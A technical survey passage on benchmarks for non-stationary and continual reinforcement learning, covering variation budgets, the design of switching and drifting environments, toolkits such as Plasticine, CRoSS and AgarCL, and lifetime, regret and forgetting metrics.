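The other common measure is the variation budget, which adds up the sizes of the changes. It has one part for rewards and one for transitions:

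$$\Delta_r = \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \max_{s,a}\left|r_{t+1}(s,a) - r_t(s,a)\right|,$$

$$\Delta_P = \sum_{t=1}^{K-1} \max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|P_{t+1}(s' \mid s,a) - P_t(s' \mid s,a)\right|.$$

For instance, if a floor becomes slippery and the chance that a step succeeds falls from 95% to 75%, the chance of staying put rises from 5% to 25%. The two differences of 0.2 add 0.4 to $\Delta_P$. A single change can add at most 2. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules differ between the steps of an episode and adds up the changes at every step. For a ten-step episode in which every step has the same rules, its budget is ten times the one given here, so budgets from different papers are comparable only if they use the same convention.

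A sudden switch and a slow drift can have the same budget. Suppose an agent can reach one of two goals in each episode, and over 50,000 episodes the left goal's reward falls from 1 to 0.25 while the right goal's rises from 0.25 to 1. If the rewards swap all at once at the midpoint, the budget $\Delta_r$ is 0.75 and there is one change point. If they change by equal steps between episodes throughout the run, $\Delta_r$ is still 0.75, but there are 49,999 change points.

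After the sudden swap, an agent that keeps going left loses 0.75 points per episode, or 750 points if it takes 1,000 episodes to change its route. Under the drift, the goals are equally good at the midpoint, and 1,000 episodes later the right-hand one is worth only 0.03 points more. An agent that changes its route then has lost about 15 points. The drift is harder to detect, though, because the rewards in neighbouring episodes differ by only 0.000015. Comparing the last few episodes with the few before won't reveal the change, so the agent has to discount old data steadily or compare periods thousands of episodes apart. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that neither setting is a special case of the other, so a theoretical limit proved for drift doesn't automatically hold for switches.

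Neither measure shows whether a change matters to the agent, either. A change of 0.001 adds as much to the count as a change of 1, and the budget is based on the largest change in any state, even one that no sensible policy visits. A designer should therefore also report how often the best policy changes and how much reward the agent loses if it keeps following the old one.

### What the designer can set

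Run and Ding classify changes by what changes, how the change unfolds, and how well the agent can observe it. For a benchmark, these three criteria divide into more specific settings.

| Setting | Choices | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | observations, rewards, dynamics, goals, or the effects of actions | which of the agent's knowledge remains useful |
| Size | from barely noticeable to a complete reversal | the cost of ignoring the change |
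| Frequency | changes per run | how long the agent can benefit from what it relearns |
| Abruptness | one jump, or many small steps | how easily the agent can detect the change |
| Recurrence | old rules return, or every change is new | whether old knowledge is worth keeping |
| Notice | announced, visible in part, or hidden | whether the agent has to discover the change |
| Cause | an independent schedule, or the agent's own actions | whether all methods face the same changes |

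When only the rewards change, a learned model of the environment's dynamics is still correct, so a model-based method may need to relearn less. A change in dynamics removes that advantage. A paper that tests only reward changes can therefore overstate how well model-based methods adapt in general.

Recurrence can also favour one kind of method. Run and Ding point out that an agent using only recent data can do very well when old rules never return, while one that keeps all its data can do well when they do. They recommend that memory tests include one case where the agent should discard old evidence and another where it should recover it.

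Telling the agent that the environment has changed makes the test easier and alters what it measures. If the agent is given a label for the rules that now apply, a good score mostly shows that it can use the label. A method can also receive information about the changes through its hyperparameters. Some of the methods that Gerogiannis and colleagues tested need the number of changes or the variation budget in advance, and others need neither. A table that includes both kinds should mark which methods had this information.

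If the agent's own actions cause the changes, the amount of change depends on how the agent behaves. For example, if a robot's joints wear out faster when it uses large forces, a forceful policy leads to more change than a gentle one, so two methods are no longer tested under the same conditions. This setup is realistic and suits a study of whether agents look after their equipment, but it can't show which method adapts better to a given change.

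Random schedules cause a milder form of the same problem. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses NS-Gym, a toolkit that sets the timing of changes separately from their size. Each step has a small probability of a small change, which persists into later episodes. The experimenters bound the changes so that, for example, gravity can't gradually fall to zero. In one task, a version of Lunar Lander, the expected number of switches is 8 in a million steps, but the actual number differs from run to run. If each step has the same independent chance of a switch, the standard deviation is about 2.8, so one run could easily have 5 switches and another 11. The experimenters publish the exact times of the switches. Drawing one schedule per seed and using it for every method helps more, because the paired analysis described earlier can then remove some of this variation.

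### Three recent designs

DARLING detects changes and restarts a learning algorithm when it finds one. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on ten small environments in runs of 50,000 episodes, using tables or linear functions instead of neural networks. In the switching conditions, the rules changed with a constant probability after each episode. The three probabilities tested give averages of about 9, 76 and 659 changes per run, while two earlier studies had used 5 and 20 changes. DARLING earned more reward than its competitors in every condition, including those with gradual drift.

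FourRoom, one of the environments, is a 40-square grid of four rooms joined by doorways, and each episode lasts ten steps. One goal is worth 1 and another 0.25. In the switching versions, the two rewards swap at each change point, while the map and the rules of movement stay the same. In the drifting version, they swap gradually, once over the whole run. Its reward budget is therefore 0.75, compared with about 6.5 to 494 on average in the switching versions, so a difference in scores between switching and drift could come from the amount of change as well as its abruptness.

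Switching and drift also differ in other ways in the study's other environments. In DeepSea, where the agent must choose the correct action at every level to reach a distant reward, switching changes which action is correct, while drift changes only the final rewards. In the five linear environments, drift moves from one set of rules to the next every 100 episodes, about 500 times per run. So "drift" can mean either a single slow transition or hundreds of fairly fast ones. These differences don't weaken comparisons between methods within a condition, but they prevent conclusions about whether switching or drift is harder.

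Forked RiverSwim, another of the ten, shows why we need to know the size of a change as well as its frequency. The agent can swim up either of two branches, and the rewards at their ends, 1 and 0.95, swap at each change point. An agent that learns one branch and ignores every later change loses at most 5% of the reward at the end. Even with 659 changes per run, the environment is therefore a weak test of adaptation, although exploring the branches is hard in itself.

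Nonaka and colleagues' RandomMDP takes the variation budget as an input. The program generates one random set of rewards and transitions to start from and another as a target. It moves the current set towards the target as fast as the budget allows, and draws a new target when it gets there. The user sets the total budget and the share of episodes with no change, separately for rewards and transitions. In the paper's experiments, the reward budget was 5 and rewards stayed fixed in 99.9% of episodes, while the transition budget was 10 and transitions stayed fixed in half. Over 10,000 episodes, this means ten reward changes of 0.5 each and 5,000 transition changes of 0.002 each.

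Separate controls for amount and abruptness let a researcher vary one while holding the other fixed. This is not possible in the switching and drifting versions of FourRoom. But each random target has its own highest possible return, so a falling score may mean that the new rules offer less reward. Nonaka and colleagues therefore also plot the return of the optimal policy, which they can calculate because the environment has only five states and five actions.

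Bohne, Petrulionyte and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Stationary Functional Bilevel Optimization*, changed the rewards in CartPole, the pole-balancing task. The agent earns 1 point per step while the pole's angle is within an interval that slides linearly over the run from (−0.2095, 0.06) to (−0.06, 0.2095) radians. At first the pole may lean up to 12 degrees to the left but only about 3 to the right, and by the end these limits are reversed. They chose the main hyperparameters in the fixed version and then evaluated the methods in both the fixed and drifting versions. Under drift, their own method, SmoothFBO, which averages its updates over time, had a mean final return of 232 over ten seeds, compared with 57 for one alternative. Even SmoothFBO's results were unreliable, with runs ranging from 5 to the maximum of 500.

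The intervals overlap, and angles between −0.06 and 0.06 earn the reward throughout, so a policy that keeps the pole nearly upright never has to change, although Bohne and colleagues say that the drift makes adaptation essential. The drift penalises agents that learned to let the pole lean to the left, which may explain why it affected the scores at all. A high score can come from adapting or from balancing well from the start.

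This environment also shows a weakness of the variation budget, which becomes very large here even though one policy is optimal throughout. The reward jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the interval, so whenever the edge moves, the reward at some angle changes by 1. Each movement, however small, therefore adds 1 to the budget.

### Graded noise as a model

Bordne and Biedenkapp's experiment is a good model for testing several levels of a disturbance, although they did not change any rules during training. They trained SAC on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (walker-run, quadruped-run and humanoid-walk) and added random noise to either the observations or the actions. The amount of noise was constant within a run and differed between conditions. Every agent trained for a million steps, with five seeds per setting.

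They compared plain SAC with three variants designed to preserve plasticity. One added layer normalisation, one reset all the networks to new random weights every 200,000 steps, and one did both. After a reset, the agent relearns from its stored data, so the earliest data no longer have extra influence from being learned first.

Noise lowers the score any method can reach, which makes raw differences hard to compare across noise levels. Scores were therefore normalised separately for each task and noise level, with 0 for a random agent and 1 for the average return of the best configuration tested at that level.

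Averaged over the tasks, the advantage of resets over plain SAC grew as observation noise increased. Resets also helped under action noise, but their advantage did not grow with the noise. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation under observation noise, but worse under action noise.

The rescaling can make a method's normalised advantage grow even when its raw lead stays the same or shrinks. Suppose a random agent scores 10, and the best configuration scores 810 with little noise and 210 with a lot. A lead of 80 points is then worth 0.1 at the low noise level and 0.4 at the high one. Chance differences between runs grow by the same factor. The normalised score measures how much of the best observed performance a method achieves, which is a reasonable basis for comparing noise levels, but a paper should also print the raw returns, as Bordne and Biedenkapp do.

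The average also combines tasks with different results. The plasticity-preserving variants improved final performance on quadruped-run and humanoid-walk but not on the easier walker-run. All four versions of SAC reached about the same final score on humanoid-walk under the strongest observation noise. The results therefore support resets for some hard tasks with noisy observations, but they don't show that resets help when the rules change, because an agent in a noisy but fixed environment has no outdated rules to unlearn.

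### One environment at four levels of change

The same approach can also work for changing rules, with FourRoom as the base. In this example, every run has 50,000 ten-step episodes, and the map, the rules of movement, the algorithm and its hyperparameters are the same at all levels. Only the rewards of the two goals change, and the better goal is always worth 1.

| Level | Rewards of the two goals | Change points | Reward budget | Times the better goal changes |
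|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 and 0.25 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare switches | swap every 10,000 episodes | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Frequent switches | swap every 500 episodes | 99 | 74.25 | 99 |
| Constant drift | full exchange every 25,000 episodes | 49,999 | about 3 | 2 |

In the drifting version, the worse goal's reward rises from 0.25 to 1 over 12,500 episodes. The other goal's reward then falls from 1 to 0.25 over the next 12,500, after which the goals switch roles and the process repeats. Changing one reward at a time is more complicated than changing both together, but it keeps the highest available reward at 1. If both changed together, they would meet at 0.625, and even a perfect agent would average only about 0.81 per episode. Its score would be 19% lower than at the other levels even though it had adapted perfectly.

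Comparing the fixed level with rare switches shows how much an agent loses by having to relearn at all. Rare and frequent switches differ only in how often the same swap happens. Rare switches and drift have the same budget, so comparing them comes closest to isolating abruptness, but they still differ in two ways. The better goal changes twice under drift and four times under rare switches, and the average loss from choosing the wrong goal is 0.375 under drift and 0.75 under rare switches. Doubling the speed of the drift would equalise the number of reversals but raise the budget to 6. Since no version matches on every measure, the paper should report all of them.

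The designer has to set the interval between switches according to how quickly the agent learns. If an agent needs 300 episodes to find the better goal in the fixed environment, a swap every 500 episodes leaves it 200 to benefit from what it has learned. If it needs 2,000, it never finishes learning before the next swap, and the frequent level mostly measures its initial learning speed. Before choosing the intervals, the designer can run a pilot on the fixed level to find out how many episodes the agent needs.

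Regular intervals can also favour a method by accident. One of the algorithms that Nonaka and colleagues studied restarts its learning on a fixed schedule, which might coincide with the switches. It is safer to draw the switch times at random while keeping their number fixed, and to use the same times for every method. The better goal should start on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the other half, in case one side is easier to reach.

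### Why the task has to stay the same

If a benchmark gets harder in every way from one level to the next, its scores mix the effects of changing rules with those of larger tasks. Suppose the fixed level used FourRoom, the switching levels used a chain of five rooms with 84 squares, and the drifting level used a simulated humanoid. If scores fell from level to level, nobody could tell which was responsible. The ranking of methods would be just as ambiguous, because a method that explores well might overtake the others in the larger maze even if it adapted no faster.

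The same confusion can arise within a single environment if the drift makes the task harder. When gravity increases during a run of Lunar Lander, a falling score may mean the agent failed to adapt or landing became harder. In the CartPole example, the rewarded interval extends only 0.06 radians on one side of upright at the beginning and end, but about 0.13 radians on both sides in the middle, so balancing is probably easiest halfway through.

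A researcher can measure how drift changes a task's difficulty by freezing the rules at several points and training fresh agents under each frozen version. If fresh agents score 20% lower under the final gravity than under the initial one, a 20% decline in the drifting run is not evidence of poor adaptation. The fresh agents need to train until their scores level off, because otherwise the scores also reflect how fast they learn.

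Researchers can vary difficulty and change independently by running an easy task and a hard task at all four levels of change. That makes eight conditions, or 80 runs per method with ten seeds per condition. They can then test whether rule changes reduce a method's performance more on the hard task than on the easy one.

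## Benchmarks from fixed to continually varying environments

Few published benchmarks for changing environments keep the task the same as the degree of change increases. For example, *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a public code framework for studying loss of plasticity, offers three settings that it describes as increasingly non-stationary: ordinary Atari games, Procgen games that switch to a new level every two million steps, and chains of robot control tasks that last a million steps each. Yuan, Wang and colleagues built it because researchers had been testing remedies for loss of plasticity without a common benchmark or protocol.

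### Thirteen remedies in one program

Plasticine includes 13 remedies, which fall into five families.

| Family | Remedies | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Resets | shrink and perturb, plasticity injection, ReDo, layer resets | bring new random weights into the network |
| Normalisation | layer normalisation, normalise-and-project | keep signals and weights at a steady scale |
| Regularisation | L2, regenerative, Parseval | penalise weights that grow, move far from their starting values, or become redundant |
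| Activation functions | CReLU, deep Fourier features | keep every unit responsive to its input |
| Optimisers | TRAC, Kron | change how gradients become weight updates |

Resets differ in how much they disturb the agent. Shrink and perturb mixes the current weights $\theta$ with freshly drawn ones:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$ this would be a complete reset, and with a small $\beta$ the agent keeps most of what it has learned. ReDo resets only the units whose average activity is very low compared with the rest of their layer. Plasticity injection leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged at first. It replaces the output $f(x)$ of the last layer with

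$$f(x) + g(x) - g_0(x),$$

where $g$ and $g_0$ start as identical copies of a new random layer and cancel out. Only $g$ then continues to learn.

One agent class implements all the remedies as functions, and a CleanRL-style training loop turns each on or off. Agents with and without a remedy therefore share the rest of their code, which removes the implementation differences that affected the PPO programs. The framework also records diagnostics during training, such as the share of inactive units.

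Remedies that share code can still differ in network size. CReLU passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal, so a layer of the same width has twice as many outputs, and the next layer needs twice as many weights. Deep Fourier features have the same effect. If either remedy does well, the larger network might be the reason, unless the researcher narrows the layers to compensate.

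The remedies can also receive different information. In Yuan and colleagues' example code, the loop calls shrink and perturb after every minibatch but plasticity injection once per task, so only plasticity injection is timed to changes in the environment. Each remedy also has its own settings, such as how often to reset or how strongly to penalise large weights. The paper lists the settings of the two base algorithms but not those of the remedies, so a reader can't tell how much tuning each remedy received.

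### What differs between Plasticine's three settings

The fixed setting uses C51, a relative of DQN that predicts a distribution over 51 possible returns. The two changing settings use PPO.

| | Fixed | New levels | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | Atari | Procgen | DeepMind Control Suite |
| Environment in the paper's figures | Demon Attack | StarPilot | Walker |
| Algorithm | C51 | PPO | PPO |
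| Observations | screen | screen | state of the body |
| Learning rate | 0.00025 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Schedule | 10 million steps | 10 levels, 2 million steps each | 1 million steps per task |

If a remedy helps on StarPilot but not on Demon Attack, the switching levels might be the reason, but so might the game, the algorithm or the learning rate. For example, after a reset, C51 can relearn from its last million stored transitions, while PPO has to collect new experience with a poor policy. Resets could therefore look better in the fixed setting than in the changing ones even if change had no effect on their value.

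It isn't clear that the third setting involves more change than the second, either. Ten Procgen levels give nine switches, while the four tasks in the control suite's Dog chain (stand, walk, run and trot) give only three, although these come twice as often. Procgen changes a game's layout and appearance but keeps its rules, whereas the Dog chain keeps the same body and physics and changes only the rewarded behaviour. Yuan and colleagues write that their continual settings cover gradual changes as well as sudden ones, but both schedules switch all at once. Some of the Dog tasks are also harder than others, so a lower score on a later task doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become worse at learning.

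The Procgen setting also tests something different from the standard 200-level protocol, because the agent can memorise each level before the next one arrives. It plays each level for two million steps, which is at least 2,000 episodes, since an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The paper gives the image size as 64 × 64 in one place and 84 × 84 in another, so anyone who rebuilds the setting will have to check the code.

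The paper shows learning curves for one environment per setting and refers readers to public logs for more results. It has no table of scores and no ranking of the remedies. The curves show the mean and standard deviation over "multiple runs", but the paper doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how uncertain the averages are. Plasticine is a useful toolkit for comparing remedies within one setting, but these curves are weak evidence about which remedy is best, and they can't show how the best remedy depends on the amount of change.

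The same code could answer that question if the game and the algorithm stayed fixed. For example, PPO could train on StarPilot for 20 million steps in each of three versions:

- one level throughout;
- ten levels in sequence, as in the present setting;
- the same ten levels in random order, with a new draw every episode.

The last two versions contain the same levels in about the same proportions and differ only in the order of the levels. If a remedy helps in the sequence but not in the mixture, it probably helps because it addresses change over time. The single level shows how the agent performs without any variety.

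### Suites built from task sequences

Most other continual suites also put existing tasks in a sequence. The Switching Arcade Learning Environment does this with whole Atari games. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents related to DQN lose the ability to learn good policies as they cycle through the games. Switching games is a much larger change than moving to a new Procgen level, because the graphics, the rules and the effects of actions all change together. The results therefore show that agents can lose the ability to learn, but they don't identify which kind of change causes the loss.

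Continual World does the same with robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as hammering and closing a tap. *COOM*, by Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, consists of task sequences in visually distinct 3D worlds based on the video game Doom. The sequences can change the appearance of the world, the objective or both (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*). This makes COOM more useful than a series of unrelated games for finding out what kind of change an agent can't handle. Researchers have mainly used both suites to test methods against forgetting, the loss of old skills as an agent learns new ones.

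These sequences are fairly short. For *CRoSS*, Denker and Gepperth (2026) wanted many more tasks, each easy enough to learn alone, so that failures would come from learning the tasks in sequence and not from the difficulty of any single task. Their suite simulates a small two-wheeled robot and a robot arm with seven joints.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Training per task | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
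| Line following | 150 | 300 episodes of up to 30 steps | one of four coloured tracks |
| Object pushing | 125 | 300 episodes of up to 30 steps | one of four objects |
| Reaching, controlling the hand | 10 | 5,000 steps | the target position |
| Reaching, controlling each joint | 8 | 20,000 steps | the target position |

In the first two benchmarks, each task shares three of its four tracks or objects with the one before, so the mix of situations changes by a quarter at a time. This is less abrupt than a switch between Atari games, but DQN still forgot the first line-following task. Its average reward per step on that task, over three runs, fell from 1.41 after training on it to 1.05 after ten tasks and −0.54 after all 150.

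In the hand-control benchmark, DQN reached the target every time when it trained on a single task. After training on ten tasks in sequence, it reached the targets in about 11%, 23% and 39% of test episodes with replay memories of 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 transitions. Denker and Gepperth attribute the whole gap to forgetting. But ten tasks of 5,000 steps produce only 50,000 transitions, so the largest memory would hold all of them. If 50,000 is the correct size (the paper elsewhere gives 20,000), the agent failed in about 61% of episodes without losing any data. Part of the gap probably has another cause, such as too little training on each task once the memory contains many. The single-task agents also had a memory of only 200 transitions, so the sequence was not the only difference between the two conditions.

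NS-Gym makes small changes to the environment at random times instead of using fixed task blocks. Experimenters can still record when each change happened, but this is harder when the agent's own progress causes the changes.

### A game that changes as the agent grows

Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026), in *The Cell Must Go On*, object that task switches model only one kind of change, which is abrupt and unrelated to what the agent does. Their platform AgarCL is based on the online game Agar.io. The agent steers a cell around an arena, eats food pellets and smaller cells, and avoids larger ones. Its reward is its gain or loss of mass. A cell of mass $m$ moves at speed

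$$v = \frac{100}{m^{0.439}},$$

so the agent starts with a mass of 25 and a speed of about 24, and slows to about 5 by the time its mass reaches 1,000. Its view also zooms out as it grows. A tactic that works for a small, fast cell may be useless for a large, slow one.

If a larger cell eats the agent, the agent starts again at mass 25, but the arena doesn't reset and the larger cell keeps the mass it gained. The game has no separate tasks and no natural end.

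AgarCL is stationary by the previous section's test, because the formula for speed never changes and the other cells follow fixed programs. The agent still experiences change because its actions have different effects as it grows, and because it sees only part of the arena. Mohamed and colleagues accept that limited observations can make fixed dynamics look non-stationary, but argue that continued learning can still help.

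DQN, PPO and SAC were trained on the full game, with eight opponents and 500 pellets, for 160 million frames with ten runs each. None of them learned an effective policy. A single SAC run took more than a week.

To test whether continued learning matters, they therefore used an easier version with 1,024 pellets that grow back faster, where PPO learned a reasonable policy. They froze its policies after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them keep playing. The frozen policies did well at first, but then their performance collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, freezing the policy did not cause a collapse.

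This is the most direct evidence that continued learning helps in AgarCL, but plain PPO didn't do well even when it kept learning. In the same easier version, its performance began to fall before 100 million frames. Adding shrink and perturb, ReDo or continual backpropagation (which keeps replacing little-used units) prevented the fall and tended to raise average performance, though results varied a lot between runs. Loss of plasticity may therefore explain part of PPO's decline, but it can't be the main obstacle in the full game, where Mohamed and colleagues saw little evidence of learning even with these remedies. They suspect that the main obstacles there are exploration and the long delay between actions and consequences. They ran the remedies with standard settings, so tuned versions might do better.

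### When learning never ends

AgarCL has fixed rules and no list of tasks, yet its developers present it as a benchmark for continual reinforcement learning. Whether that is right depends on the definition. The one that Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023 doesn't mention tasks or change points. It calls a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, explain it in terms of a search. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all possible histories of actions and observations, and $\Pi$ the set of policies that the agent can represent. A learning rule

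$$\sigma : \mathcal{H} \to \Delta(\Pi)$$

assigns to each history a probability distribution over policies. An agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one policy for all future interactions. The problem is continual if every agent that stops in this way does worse than the best agents, which keep searching.

Whether a problem is continual depends on $\Pi$, the set of policies the agent can represent, as well as on the environment. In FourRoom, two goals worth 1 and 0.25 swap rewards from time to time. If the swaps go on forever and the agent can represent only "go left" and "go right", the best agent has to keep switching between the two, so the problem is continual. If $\Pi$ also includes a policy that remembers the last episode and switches goals whenever the reward was 0.25, that policy follows every swap. An agent can settle on it and stop learning, so the problem is no longer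 continual, even though the environment is the same. Behdin and colleagues note that changing the learning rule can have the same effect.

A finite list of labelled tasks can fail to meet the definition for a similar reason. If there are ten tasks, a large enough network can learn a behaviour for each and use the label to choose between them, and then it has nothing left to learn. Removing the label may not help, because in Atari the screen already shows which game is running. Repeating the list doesn't help either, unless the network is too small to hold all ten behaviours and has to relearn some of them each time their tasks return. So whether a suite is a continual problem can depend on the size of the network.

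An environment without change points can also meet the definition. Behdin and colleagues cite earlier work in which an agent that kept adjusting beat one that converged, in a stationary environment with incomplete observations. AgarCL may be another such case, but the collapse of the frozen PPO agents doesn't prove it. The definition concerns the best agents, and a better policy with a memory might play well at every size without further learning.

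A finite experiment can show at most that learning was still useful when the experiment ended, not that learning should never stop. Behdin and colleagues give a small example, a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts. A frozen policy fails as friction builds up, while an agent that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also describe an experiment by Abel and colleagues in an environment that switches between sets of rules, where a Q-learning agent with a constant step size did better than one that converged.

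Suites that don't meet the definition can still test particular abilities well. Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual problems from difficulties that come from the learning method, such as loss of plasticity. A sequence of ten levels can reveal loss of plasticity even if an ideal agent would eventually stop learning. But a high score on the sequence doesn't show that a method can learn indefinitely.

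### The dispute over task boundaries and resets

Meinert and colleagues want evidence for continual learning to come from agents that live one uninterrupted life. They set three conditions:

1. Nobody tells the agent which task it faces or when the task changes.
2. Nobody resets the world to an earlier state or undoes the consequences of the agent's actions.
3. The agent keeps learning throughout.

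Meinert and colleagues object to labels and announcements because an agent given a label doesn't have to work out which behaviour to use, and an agent given a task boundary doesn't have to work out when to store what it has learned. In Continual World and COOM, the methods receive the boundaries and use the task's identity, either as an input or to select a separate output layer for each task. CRoSS contains a less obvious signal. In line following and object pushing, the share of random actions jumps back to 50% at the start of each new task and then falls to 20%, so the agent explores more when it needs to, without first having to notice that something has changed. Meinert and colleagues don't object to instructions that describe a desired outcome without revealing the experimenter's division into tasks.

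Resets remove difficulties that matter outside the laboratory. A reset can refill a resource that the agent has used up or rescue a robot that has fallen into a corner. It also breaks the link between an early action and a late consequence. If the agent doesn't know about the reset, a stable world may look inconsistent to it, because a resource it used up has come back.

Behdin and colleagues support part of this case. They argue that an agent faces a continual problem if it can't find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal while in use. Their examples include a ride-hailing service in which each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Nobody can return such a system to an earlier state. They criticise current benchmarks for adding changes to existing tasks, and would like simulated worlds too rich for any finite agent to learn everything useful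 in them. But they state that both episodic and uninterrupted problems can be continual, and don't demand an end to episodes.

The main argument for known task boundaries is that they make the causes of failure easier to find. Denker and Gepperth could train on each reaching task alone, which showed that none of them was too hard for DQN. AgarCL's full game allows no such comparison. When all the methods failed, the researchers could not tell from the score whether the cause was exploration, delayed consequences, limited observations or the changing speed of the cell. Mohamed and colleagues therefore built a series of mini-games, the first group of which has fixed-length episodes. In the first mini-game, the agent follows a square trail of pellets without losing mass over time, and the second adds the loss of mass. Meinert and colleagues accept the value of such tests. They write that predefined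 sequences allow controlled comparisons, and that AgarCL's overall score is hard to attribute to any one ability.

Much of this disagreement goes away because only the experimenter, not the agent, needs to know when the rules changed to isolate a cause. Meinert and colleagues describe an experiment in Jelly Bean World, a simulated world that never resets and contains scattered objects. The objects' rewards reversed on a fixed schedule that the agent was not told about. The experimenters could line up each learning curve with the reversals, while the agent still had to discover them.

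Announcing the change can be useful as a second condition. LoCA, a test of agents that learn a model of their environment, changes the reward in one region and checks whether the agent revises its plans elsewhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted poorly because their large replay memories still contained outdated experience. In another version, they cleared their memory at a signal when the change came, but then forgot what they had learned about regions they no longer visited. This showed that they had a problem besides failing to notice the change, which the unannounced version alone would not have revealed.

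Resets are harder to give up. Without them, each agent's earlier behaviour determines its situation when the environment changes. An AgarCL agent that had grown large would face new rules from a different position than one that had just been eaten, so a later difference in their scores could come from either the change or their starting positions. Resetting every agent to the same state at the change would make the comparison fair, but it would erase the consequences of earlier behaviour that Meinert and colleagues want to keep.

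If a simulator can save its complete state, an experimenter can measure the effect of a change without resetting the environment or the agent. Just before the change, the experimenter copies both, including the agent's weights, memory and optimiser state. One copy continues under the old rules and the other under the new ones, so any systematic difference between them is an effect of the change. Because the copies also diverge by chance, the experimenter has to repeat this with many independently trained agents. The comparison shows how much the change reduces each method's performance. A test from common starting states is still useful, because the methods are in different situations when the change happens.

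## Measuring and tuning agents that must keep learning

The usual final score averages returns from the end of training. If the environment changes during training, that score measures performance only under the last set of rules, and it depends on when the experiment stopped.

Suppose the two goals in FourRoom, worth 1 and 0.25, swap rewards every 500 episodes, and agents are scored by their average reward over the last 100 episodes. After each swap, one agent takes 400 episodes to change its route and another takes 50. If the experiment ends just before a swap, both agents score 1. If it ends 100 episodes after a swap, the slow agent scores 0.25 and the fast one 0.625.

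### Scores for the whole lifetime

The simplest remedy is to count everything. The lifetime average reward over $T$ steps is

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t,$$

a measure that *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists among the common ones. In the example, the slow agent averages 0.4 per episode and the fast one 0.925. An agent that always goes left averages 0.625, so the slow agent would have earned more by ignoring the swaps, even though its final score can be perfect.

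An average of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how much reward was available. Dynamic regret compares the agent with the best policy for the rules of each episode:

$$\mathrm{DR} = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(V^*_t - V_t^{\pi_t}\right).$$

Here $V^*_t$ is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve in episode $t$, and $V_t^{\pi_t}$ is the expected return of the agent's own policy. The slow agent's dynamic regret is 300 points per 500 episodes and the fast agent's is 37.5. Ordinary regret is a poor test of adaptation because it compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole run. The agent that always goes left would have zero ordinary regret after an even number of blocks.

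If all methods face the same schedule of changes, dynamic regret and lifetime average return rank them identically, because the best possible total is the same for all of them. Dynamic regret also shows how much room for improvement remains, but it requires the optimal return under every set of rules, which researchers can calculate for a small grid but not for Atari. When they can't calculate it, they can estimate it from the scores of fresh agents trained under each frozen set of rules.

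Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, object to using average reward in worlds that never reset. An agent may early on enter a region it can't leave, and its average then depends largely on how much reward that region offers. They propose measuring deviation regret, which is based on the agent's decisions in the situations it actually encountered, rather than on a comparison with an ideal sequence of actions it could never have carried out. Their objection matters for uninterrupted worlds like AgarCL, but has much less force when every episode starts from the same distribution of states.

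### Forgetting and transfer

Lifetime reward doesn't show why an agent did badly. It may have learned new tasks slowly, or it may have lost old skills and had to relearn them. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, separate these causes with three measures. Their main sequence contains $N = 20$ robot-arm tasks, made up of the same ten tasks twice over, and SAC trains on each for $\Delta$ = 1 million steps. Let $p_i(t)$ be the success rate on task $i$ at time $t$, whether or not the agent is currently training on that task. Average performance is

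$$P(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(t),$$

and its value at the end of the sequence, $P(T)$, is the traditional score. Forgetting is the drop in success between the end of training on a task and the end of the whole sequence:

$$F_i = p_i(i\Delta) - p_i(T).$$

Forward transfer measures whether earlier tasks helped the agent learn the present one. Let $m_i$ be the agent's success rate on task $i$, averaged over the $\Delta$ steps in which it trains on that task. Let $m_i^{\text{ref}}$ be the same average for a reference agent that trains on task $i$ alone. Then

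$$FT_i = \frac{m_i - m_i^{\text{ref}}}{1 - m_i^{\text{ref}}}.$$

An $FT_i$ of 0 means that earlier training made no difference, 1 means that the agent succeeded from the first step, and a negative value means that earlier training did harm. Benchmarks report the averages of $F_i$ and $FT_i$ over all tasks.

Two agents can reach the same final performance for opposite reasons. In this example, both learn task 1 equally well and then train on task 2, where a reference agent would average a success rate of 0.5.

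| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on task 1 after training on it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success on task 1 at the end | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Success on task 2 at the end | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Final average performance | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Forgetting of task 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average success while learning task 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Forward transfer to task 2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

Agent A retained the old task but could hardly learn the new one. Agent B learned the new task faster than an agent starting from scratch but forgot most of the old one. If both averaged 0.5 while learning task 1, their success on the current task, averaged over the whole run, is 0.35 for A and 0.55 for B. B is the better choice if task 1 never returns. If it does return, the better choice depends on how quickly B can relearn it. The agents also need different improvements, with more plasticity for A and better memory for B.

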